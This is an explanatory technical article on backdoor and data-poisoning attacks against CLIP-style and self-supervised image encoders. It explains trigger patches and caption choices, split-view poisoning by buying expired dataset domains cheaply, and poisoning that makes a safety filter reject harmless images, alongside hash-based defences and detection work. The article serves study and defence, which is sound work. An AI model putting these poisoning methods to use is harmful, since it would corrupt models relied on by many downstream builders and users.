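# Backdoors in self-supervised, contrastive and vision-language models

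## How image encoders are trained, used and given a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a photograph. The model labels photographs without the patch about as well as other models of its kind do, but when the patch is present it gives the answer the attacker chose, largely regardless of what the photograph shows.

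Researchers first demonstrated backdoors on ordinary image classifiers, which learn from pictures labelled by people. Much of computer vision has since moved to image encoders, which are large general-purpose networks that a company or research group trains on unlabelled images or on image-caption pairs copied from the web. Other people download an encoder and use it to build their own systems, such as a classifier for product photos or an assistant that answers questions about pictures. This saves them the cost of training, but a single backdoor in the encoder can end up in many systems whose builders had no dealings with the attacker.

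### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a vector, which is just a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector is the embedding. Inputs with similar content should get similar vectors, and the usual yardstick is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The single entries of an embedding rarely mean anything to a person, so nobody can spot a bad one by reading it.

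Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, to lower a score called the loss. In supervised learning, the loss compares the network's outputs with human labels. Self-supervised learning replaces the labels with a task built from the data itself. In contrastive learning, the main kind covered here, that task is to match pairs, so training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of other pairs further apart.

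### The loss for two views of one image

SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, shows the idea in its plainest form. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two augmented views of each, that is, two copies with random changes such as a crop, a colour shift or a blur. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ maps a view $\tilde{x}_i$ to an embedding $h_i=f(\tilde{x}_i)$, and a small extra network $g$, the projection head, maps the embedding to a shorter vector $z_i=g(h_i)$. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, their loss is

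$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over all $2N-1$ views other than $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, and the smaller it is, the more small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss for the batch is the average of $\ell_{i,j}$ over all matching pairs, with each pair counted in both orders. This family of losses is called InfoNCE.

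The fraction is the probability of correctly picking, from all the other views, the one that came from the same picture as view $i$. The largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried had 8,192 images, which gives 16,383 views to choose from. An encoder that made all of them equally similar to view $i$ would have a loss of $\log 16{,}383$, about 9.7. The loss falls as the view from the same picture becomes more similar to view $i$ relative to the others.

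The contrastive loss can be reduced by using any feature that the two views share, useful or not. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one image tend to have similar mixes of colours, so a colour histogram alone can be enough to match them, without any information about the objects. They therefore distorted the colours as well as cropping the images. After training, they discarded the projection head and kept $f$, so later users work with the embedding $h$, not $z$.

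### The two-way loss for images and captions

CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1 and both in the same space, and let $s_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ be their cosine similarity. The loss is

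$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to an image's own caption among the $N$ captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the same for a caption and the $N$ images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had about 1.07 billion wrong pairings to push apart. They also learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07. At that value, raising a pair's cosine similarity by 0.07 multiplies the odds of a match by about 2.7.

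Nothing in this formula refers to what an image shows. A caption counts as correct because it came with the image, so learning a deliberately false caption lowers the loss just as learning any other caption does.

Masked-image training reconstructs hidden parts of an image instead of matching pairs, and it depends little on augmentation. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into square patches, hid 75% of them at random and ran the encoder on the rest. A small second network, the decoder, then rebuilt the missing pixels, and the loss was the mean squared error on the hidden patches. After training, they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

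### What people do with a trained encoder

Zero-shot classification needs a text encoder alongside the image encoder, so it works with CLIP but not SimCLR. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and embeds the descriptions. A new image gets the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding, with no further training. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Putting the class name into "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 such templates added another 3.5.

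A user with labelled examples can do better by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the frozen encoder's embeddings as input. This raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 85.4%. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder's weights, which can raise accuracy much further. For one of the masked encoders, He and colleagues measured 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning.

Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging encoders because fine-tuning can make up for, and so hide, what the encoder failed to learn during pretraining. The choice also affects security, because a linear probe leaves any backdoor in the encoder unchanged, while fine-tuning changes the weights that carry it but may not remove it.

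An encoder can also supply the visual input to a multimodal assistant, a language model that answers questions about images. The embeddings go to the language model, usually through a small connecting network, and the model outputs text instead of a class. An attacker who can manipulate the embeddings may be able to steer this text.

### Backdoor, trigger and target

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the first attack of this kind on neural networks in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier for US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on signs without a sticker dropped by less than 1%. Users normally check a classifier on held-out validation images, but this doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of those images has the sticker.

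*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor in a classifier $h$ by two conditions. If $x$ is a clean input whose true class is $y$, then $h(x)=y$. If $x^\star$ is an input with the trigger, then $h(x^\star)=t$, where $t$ is the target. An encoder has no classes, so its target is a place in embedding space. The backdoored encoder maps triggered images near the embedding of, say, a speed-limit sign, and maps clean images where it should. In an assistant, the target can be a particular answer.

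The trigger need not be a patch. Li and colleagues also tried slightly boosting one frequency across the whole image, and using a second network to generate a different pattern for each input. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, mentions face-recognition systems with backdoors that respond to sunglasses or earrings.

Targeted poisoning is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack. The attacker tampers with the training data in both, but targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input and leaves no trigger to reuse. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, carried out such an attack with a single poison image when the victim adapted an existing network, and with about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. The attack did not reduce overall performance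 or require control over the labels. The attacker must choose the target image before poisoning the data, whereas an attacker with a backdoor can add the trigger to new images later.

To create an adversarial example, an attacker takes a finished model and finds a small change to an input that makes the model's output wrong, without interfering with training. Gu and colleagues compared such inputs to bugs in a model that has not been tampered with. NIST distinguishes attacks by what the attacker controls. An adversarial example requires control of the test input, targeted poisoning requires control of training data, and backdoor poisoning requires both, because the trigger must be planted during training and later shown to the model.

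The distinction is less clear to someone who has only the finished model. Researchers have found single perturbations that fool a clean model on many different images, and these look much like triggers. So a pattern that reliably flips predictions is grounds for suspicion, but does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### A worked example

Suppose the embeddings have three entries instead of hundreds, and a user wants a zero-shot classifier for three kinds of road sign. The text embeddings, in the table below, all have length 1. A clean photograph of a stop sign has the embedding $(6,2,3)$, whose length is $\sqrt{36+4+9}=7$. Its similarity to the yield sign's text embedding is therefore $(6\times0.6+2\times0.8+3\times0)/7=5.2/7$, and the other similarities are calculated the same way. If somebody puts the trigger on the same photograph, the backdoored image encoder outputs $(2,3,6)$,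 which also has length 7.

| Class description | Text embedding | Similarity, clean image | Similarity, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a stop sign | (1, 0, 0) | 6/7 = 0.857 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| a photo of a yield sign | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.2/7 = 0.743 | 3.6/7 = 0.514 |
| a photo of a speed-limit sign | (0, 0, 1) | 3/7 = 0.429 | 6/7 = 0.857 |

The model classifies the clean image as a stop sign and the triggered image as a speed-limit sign. CLIP turns similarities into probabilities by dividing them by $\tau$, exponentiating, and scaling the results to sum to 1. With $\tau=0.07$, the clean image gets a probability of 83.5% for stop sign and 16.3% for yield sign. The triggered image gets 99.2% for speed-limit sign. The wrong label has a higher probability than the correct one had on the clean image, so a rule that sends low-probability predictions to a human would let this one through.

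The backdoor changes only the image embedding, while the class descriptions and their embeddings stay the same. Its effect therefore depends on the list of classes the user chooses. If the user removes the speed-limit sign from the list, the triggered photograph is classified as a yield sign, by 0.514 to 0.286, which is still wrong but is not the label the attacker wanted.

Real models show the same movement. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) compared the embeddings of pairs of unrelated images in a CLIP model they had backdoored. The cosine similarity was about 0.1 for ordinary pairs and 0.78 when both images carried the trigger patch, so the patch mostly determined the embedding.

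### Two numbers for judging an attack

A result on one image is weak evidence, so experiments report rates over many test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy can each mislead on their own. If the attacker's target label is "speed-limit sign", a broken classifier that gives every image that label has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. No one would deploy it, so it is useless as an attack. High clean accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker tries to keep it high.

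Attack success rate and clean accuracy both need a baseline. A model without a backdoor will score above zero on attack success if the test set includes images that belong to the target class. Clean accuracy means little without a figure for the same training on unpoisoned data. In one experiment, Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images for SimCLR. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they measured an attack success rate of 98.3% and a clean accuracy of 82.1%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same kind of attack gave an attack success rate of 42.4% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%. The 47.8% does not by itself show that the backdoor lowered accuracy, since a hundred classes are harder to tell apart than ten.

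For an encoder, both numbers also depend on whatever is built on top of it. Carlini and Terzis had backdoored models that failed as zero-shot classifiers, while a linear probe on the same encoder did not fail. A success rate reported for an encoder therefore needs a statement of how the encoder was used.

### Where a backdoor gets in

Planting a backdoor through the training data requires the least control over the encoder. The attacker controls only some of the images or image-caption pairs, not the architecture, the loss or the later uses of the encoder. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples he controls, so the same rate means more examples in a larger dataset. Carlini and Terzis made a zero-shot classifier misclassify about half of triggered images at a rate of 0.01%, which was 300 pairs in their set of 3 million. At the size of CLIP's training set, the same rate would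 be 40,000 pairs.

In principle, the defender who trains the model is best placed to find poisoned examples, because they are all in the dataset, but nobody reads hundreds of millions of captions. Even reading them all might not expose the attack. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose label or caption already fits the target, so there is no false caption to find.

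Some encoders are trained by federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) treats federated learning as a separate stage of attack. A malicious participant can poison its own data or tamper with the updates it sends, and the organiser sees only the updates, not the images.

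An attacker who can change the released weights has far more control. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers both a dishonest provider who trains the encoder and a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. Either can set every weight directly instead of relying on training to pick up the trigger, but neither controls the downstream user's labelled data or training. The user can inspect the architecture and weights and test the encoder on any images she chooses, but she usually can't see the data it was trained on. Comparing the file with the original would expose a republisher's changes, but there is no clean original to compare with if the provider inserted the backdoor.

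Adapting the model afterwards does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. NIST also lists control of the source code among an attacker's possible capabilities. An attacker who secretly changes a training library can backdoor the weights that users receive without altering the dataset.

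The remaining way to insert a backdoor is during later adaptation. The encoder itself may be clean, but the attacker controls the labelled examples used for fine-tuning or supplies a small ready-made add-on, such as a learned prompt, which is a few trained input vectors that adapt a frozen model without changing its weights. Jia and colleagues point out that attacks on the training of a downstream classifier cannot work without such training, as in plain zero-shot use. The defender has some advantages, since the adaptation set is often small enough to look through and she can compare the adapted model with the original encoder. But a check made at download cannot detect a backdoor added afterwards.

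The routes can also combine. A provider acting in good faith may train on scraped pairs that an attacker poisoned and then release the weights under its own name. If the training implanted a backdoor, an authentic copy that matches the release byte for byte will contain it too.

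## Collecting image-text pairs from the web

Public datasets for training CLIP-style models are usually lists of image web addresses and captions, and users have to download the images themselves. Each caption is normally the alt text that a web page supplies for people who can't see the image. The best-known lists come from LAION, a non-profit research organisation. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, it downloaded the images, computed CLIP embeddings to score how well each one matched its text, and then discarded the images.

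Copyright, privacy and size are all reasons for leaving the images out. LAION licenses its LAION-5B list of 5.85 billion pairs for almost any use, but the images remain under their owners' copyright. According to the documentation of img2dataset, the download tool that LAION recommends, downloading all of LAION-5B took ten machines seven days and filled 240 terabytes.

*DataComp* (2023) released its CommonPool of 12.8 billion pairs as a list too. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues reported 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp lists, including half a million in October 2024. Those figures include smaller subsets and count downloads of the lists, not the images.

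### Split-view poisoning

The maintainer who compiles a list and the user who downloads from it visit the same address at different times. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that the owner of the address can replace or remove the picture between those visits. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and called the attack split-view poisoning.

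The attack works because domain registrations expire, and if the holder stops paying to renew one, anyone can buy the name. The buyer then controls every address under it, including those in the dataset's list. When someone later runs the downloader, the buyer's server can return any picture, and the downloader saves it with the old caption.

The attacker needs no inside help, since the list of addresses people will fetch is public. But he has to use the existing captions, because he can't change them or add rows. The attack also doesn't affect anyone who downloaded the images before he took over the domain. An attacker could also swap images by hacking a website or altering unencrypted traffic, but Carlini and colleagues used only expired domains.

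### What control over the images costs

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. An expired domain was buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, was selling it directly. They left out names held by squatters, because buying from them is often slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by dataset images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would cover.

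| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

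Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even a dataset downloaded as soon as it is released can contain some. When COYO-700M was released during the study, about 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, so some of the earliest domains had time to lapse.

The cheapest domains go a long way. At prices from July 2023, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year. For a set of 400 million pairs, 0.01% is 40,000 images, so each image costs

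$$\frac{\$60}{40{,}000}=\$0.0015,$$

or 0.15 cents. Further images cost more, because the attacker has used up the best bargains. The $1,000 budget covered about 204,000 images in LAION-400M, at roughly half a cent each.

Carlini and Terzis had planted their trigger at the same rate, 0.01%, but they could also write the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain controls only the images.

### Downloads, and a search for real attacks

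Owning an expired domain helps an attacker only if people are still downloading its images. To measure how often they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset: the three with the most images and three chosen at random. They logged requests from August 2022 onward. Their server answered every image request with an error, so nobody's dataset changed.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers therefore counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, including at least one on each of the six domains. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

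LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month by this count. Across all the datasets, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number was probably higher, since the rules don't count anyone who spreads a download over several machines or fetches only part of a list. Partial downloads are common for the largest datasets. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, takes almost all its images from LAION-2B-en.

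Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, where they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten images. One fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image. Comparing the files byte by byte revealed two more, but in both cases the registration had only lapsed temporarily and the site had re-encoded its images.

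For LAION-400M, they had only the original image embeddings, which they compared with images downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This is reasonable evidence against a large attack on those two datasets by domain purchase at that time. The search would not have caught a hacked server whose domain stayed with its owner, and in LAION-400M it could easily have missed a small attack. It also does not cover anything after 2023.

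### The experiment on LAION-400M

The attacker's main limitation is that they can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing the images is enough. They simulated the attack in their own copy of LAION-400M, using only pairs whose images were hosted on domains that could be bought.

The first aim was to make a CLIP model mislabel a particular photograph. The experiment used ten ImageNet classes whose names appeared in at least 1,000 of the available captions. For the class "apple", the attack replaced the pictures in 1,000 pairs whose captions contained that word with copies of a single unrelated photograph. Contrastive training moves an image's embedding towards the embeddings of its captions, so this photograph's embedding would move towards those of captions that mentioned apples. The domains for all ten classes cost at most $1,000 in total.

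The second aim was to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures. The filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts. The researchers chose ten harmless images and used each to replace 1,000 pictures from image-text pairs that LAION had marked as unsafe. The domains hosting those pictures also cost less than $1,000.

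They trained one model on the data for all twenty attacks at once, because training CLIP is expensive. As a zero-shot classifier, the model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten chosen photographs. The attack on the safety filter worked for nine of its ten images according to the appendix, while the main text gives a success rate above 90%. Each attack replaced 1,000 images out of about 400 million, or 0.00025%. These figures are rough because they come from one training run with ten targets per aim, but they show that an attacker can succeed without changing any captions.

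All of this was targeted poisoning and planted no trigger, so the 0.00025% is not an estimate of how much data a backdoor needs.

### Ways to close the gap

A maintainer can publish each row with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of the image file. The downloader recomputes the hash and drops any image that doesn't match. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash when the hash function is sound, as SHA-256 is, so this check catches every image swapped after the maintainer computed the hash. It can't detect an image that was already malicious by then.

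Enforcing the hashes makes the dataset much smaller, because websites often resize and re-encode their images, and even the smallest change gives a different hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. A user who enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

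Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its images had changed, meaning that their CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.99 with those of the originals. A hash check would have rejected all of these images, as well as files with changes too small to bring the similarity below 0.99.

A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like and tolerates small changes, so filtering with one would keep most re-encoded files. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

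Another partial measure would be to check domain ownership, as in the search for real cases. A collector could keep changed images unless the domain had changed hands since the list came out. This should discard far fewer images than strict hashing, but it would miss images swapped on a hacked site.

If the maintainers host the images themselves, every user gets the same files and the gap disappears. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can do this because its images are understood to be in the public domain. The maintainers pay for storage and transfer, and the dataset is far smaller than LAION-5B. Openly licensed photographs would add to the supply, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that images under Creative Commons licences rarely come with the captions needed for training.

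Large developers can also collect their own data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) used such a dataset, with 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. If the developer keeps the list of URLs private, an attacker can't look up which expired domains are in it. But a fresh crawl has no earlier, trusted copy to compare with, so an image that is malicious on the day of the crawl enters the dataset.

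Wikipedia takes its regular snapshots in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict roughly when an article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles before anyone reverted them. They called this attack frontrunning.

The image addresses in a crawl may already be old when the images are downloaded. Hong and colleagues describe how CommonPool's creators took addresses from web archives dating from 2014 to 2022 and then downloaded the images. Some images could have been swapped before that download, in which case the recorded hashes would match the wrong files.

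### Which datasets have hashes, and who checks them

At the time of Carlini and colleagues' study, only two of their ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, included hashes of the image files, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them. After the researchers warned the maintainers, CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published hashes, but three large web datasets released later in 2023 did not. The programme committee that reviewed the study for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

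Among the lists in current use, CommonPool has a SHA-256 hash for every image, which *DataComp* labels as a safeguard against poisoning. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B with 5.5 billion pairs, has hashes too. LAION (2024) explains that it computed them in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, and that comparing them ensures only previously checked images enter a training set. This protection depends on the user making the comparison. It also requires hashes of the images themselves. An earlier LAION release had hashes of only the address and caption text, which can't show whether an image has changed.

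Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to img2dataset, but it is off by default, according to a mid-2024 copy of the tool's documentation. The tool still computes a SHA-256 hash of each file it downloads, which gives users a record of what they received, but it compares that hash with the published one only if they turn on verification. The documentation describes the check as a way to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional for the same reason, since many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

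Two recent projects describe checks that would not detect an image replaced by an attacker. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 pairs from a Re-LAION list after testing whether each address still responded, a test that an attacker's server would pass. *Theia* (2026) downloaded 100,000 images from a different list, with safeguards against incomplete files and error pages saved as images, but these would not catch a complete image with the wrong content.

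*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that a recent crawl of 372 million DataComp addresses returned a file for 76.1% of them and a usable image for 39.6%. Most of the loss after download came from images that were too small. An image counted as usable if the file opened and met the quality rules, so a swapped picture of adequate size would also count.

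## How few poisoned pairs are enough in image-text pretraining

Carlini and Terzis studied an attacker who can supply both images and captions, for instance by publishing web pages that a crawler later copies. The attacker can therefore pair a triggered image with any text.

### Why the captions vary

Carlini and Terzis made the poisoned pairs by putting the same checkerboard patch on many different images and giving each one a caption about the target. If the target is "basketball", the captions are sentences from the training data that contain that word. A few fit badly, such as one about a hoop with no net on the side of a house, but the attack still works because most describe basketball.

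The poisoned images differ so that the patch is the only thing they have in common. The captions also vary, to make the image encoder learn the patch. In an ordinary classifier, the attacker sets a false label, and the network can lower its loss only by mapping the image to that label. In CLIP, moving either the image embedding or the caption embedding closer to the other lowers the loss. If every poisoned image had the same caption, the text encoder could move that caption's embedding towards the images, and the image encoder would learn nothing about the patch.

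To fit poisoned pairs with hundreds of different captions, the text encoder would have to move hundreds of embeddings. Those captions also accompany genuine basketball pictures elsewhere in the data, so moving their embeddings would raise the loss on those pairs. Changing the image encoder so that any image with the patch lands near the basketball captions is simpler, because it lowers the loss on all the poisoned pairs at once. Carlini and Terzis made this argument but did not report a comparison with a single repeated caption.

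### Three pairs for one photograph, 300 for a trigger

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on the 3 million pairs in CC3M, using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the image encoder. They trained each model for 30 passes over the data in batches of 1,024, which took roughly 100 GPU-hours. They trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates. These runs produced the zero-shot success rate of about 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy. The paper's text gives the lowest poisoning rate as 0.0005%, but the plotted results start at 150 pairs, which is 0.005%.

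Targeted poisoning, in which the attacker repeats one photograph with varied captions about a wrong class, took far fewer pairs. With three such pairs among the 3 million, the model gave the photograph the chosen label, out of 1,000 possible ones, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a set of 15 million from YFCC, another collection of captioned web images, the attack worked 20% of the time. With 32 trials, these rates have standard errors of about 9 and 7 percentage points respectively, so the true gap between the two datasets could be small.

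A model can memorise a single photograph, and CLIP models overfit their training data. A backdoor is harder to plant because the encoder must learn to react to the patch on images it was not trained on.

### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for a study of what makes the attack stronger or weaker. Carlini and Terzis therefore switched to a less noisy measure, the backdoor z-score, and trained eight models per setting. It compares how similar unrelated images are with and without the patch:

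$$z=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}}-\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}}$ is the average cosine similarity between two images with the patch, $\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for two images without it, and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation of the similarities between clean images. Carlini and Terzis described the gap between the two averages, 0.78 and 0.1, as five standard deviations, so $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ must have been about $0.68/5=0.136$.

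Their printed definition divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a variance of $0.136^2\approx0.0185$, the score would be about 37, but the scores they report run from about 0 to 6. The formula is evidently a slip, and the scores make sense only as numbers of standard deviations.

They justified the measure by showing that two images are far more likely to get the same label when their embeddings are more similar. But the z-score does not depend on the target. If the patch moved all triggered images to one spot far from the target's text embedding, the score would be high even though the attack would fail. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded only about 50% of the time when the score was about 5.

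Cosine similarity also cannot exceed 1, so with these figures $z$ has a ceiling of $0.9/0.136\approx6.6$. Settings that score between 5 and 6 are all close to this ceiling, but they could still differ in how often the attack succeeds.

### Patch size, placement and model size

With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch of 2 × 2 pixels did not work, but one of 4 × 4 did, though it covers only 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image. A person scrolling through thumbnails could therefore miss the trigger. Larger patches worked better up to 16 × 16, the size Carlini and Terzis used elsewhere. Patches of 32 × 32 did no better than that and may have done slightly worse.

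The best placement for the trigger patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch that was always in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement gave the stronger backdoor, and the patch worked wherever it appeared on a test image. A trigger that a defender knows of in one corner may therefore also work elsewhere.

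Larger models were easier to backdoor. An encoder with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger. Models with 5 million parameters varied widely, with one scoring 5.4 and another 0.3. Those with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so the trend has been shown only for small models.

### Why a later experiment reached 100%

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* as part of their work on a detector for poisoned pairs. They also trained on CC3M, although expired links left them with only 2.3 million pairs. They tried more triggers and a second image encoder, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into squares and processes them as a sequence. They always used "banana" as the target.

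| Trigger | Rate, ResNet-50 | Success, ResNet-50 | Rate, ViT-B/16 | Success, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Same patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.07% | 19.0% |
| Photo filter (Nashville) | 0.1% | 78.7% | 0.1% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 0.1% | 12.2% |
| Faint overlaid picture (Blend) | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 95.8% |
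| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 0.1% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 82.9% |
| Generated pattern (BLTO) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 13.2% |

Huang and colleagues used a coarse grid to look for the lowest poisoning rate that gave a substantial success rate. For the patch, they settled on 0.1% with ViT-B/16 and 0.01% with ResNet-50, which suggests that the transformer needed more poison, but they did not report results for the rates they rejected. Their compute budget of about 1,800 GPU-hours for 18 combinations, at roughly 100 hours each, implies one model per cell, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 83.8% and 12.2% for warping is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that a success rate for one encoder does not carry over to another.

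Huang and colleagues described their patch result as a reproduction of Carlini and Terzis, but their attack succeeded twice as often at the same poisoning rate and with fewer poisoned pairs, about 230. A likely reason is that they replaced the captions with template sentences such as "a photo of a banana", and the zero-shot test uses the same kind of template to describe the classes. Training therefore pushed the triggered images towards almost exactly the text embeddings that the test compared them with. Carlini and Terzis avoided templates in their backdoor experiments so as not to assume that the attacker knows how users will phrase the classes, though that isn't a large assumption, since the standard templates are public.

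Templates are not essential, though. The clean-label attack left the captions unchanged and still reached 95% success with ResNet-50, but at seven times the poisoning rate. The two teams also used different optimisers and learning rates, and "banana" is a common word in CC3M, which may make it an easy target. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

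Another reason for caution is that all these models are poor classifiers. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was about 17% with ResNet-50 and about 15% with ViT-B/16, compared with 76.2% for the original CLIP. The poison did not cause this, since accuracy stayed at about 16% when Huang and colleagues removed suspicious pairs and retrained. They attributed their low figure to the small dataset. Even so, a trigger may override the predictions of such inaccurate models more easily than it would override confident, correct ones.

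The available evidence doesn't support that worry, but it is limited. Huang and colleagues repeated the patch attack with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned on two datasets, Conceptual 12M and RedCaps, a set of captioned images from Reddit. The attack succeeded on 100% of images with Conceptual 12M and 96.9% with RedCaps, while clean accuracy was 27.1% and 29.9% respectively. Results for the weaker triggers varied unpredictably. Warping, for example, succeeded on 92.3% of images with Conceptual 12M but only 35.8% with RedCaps.

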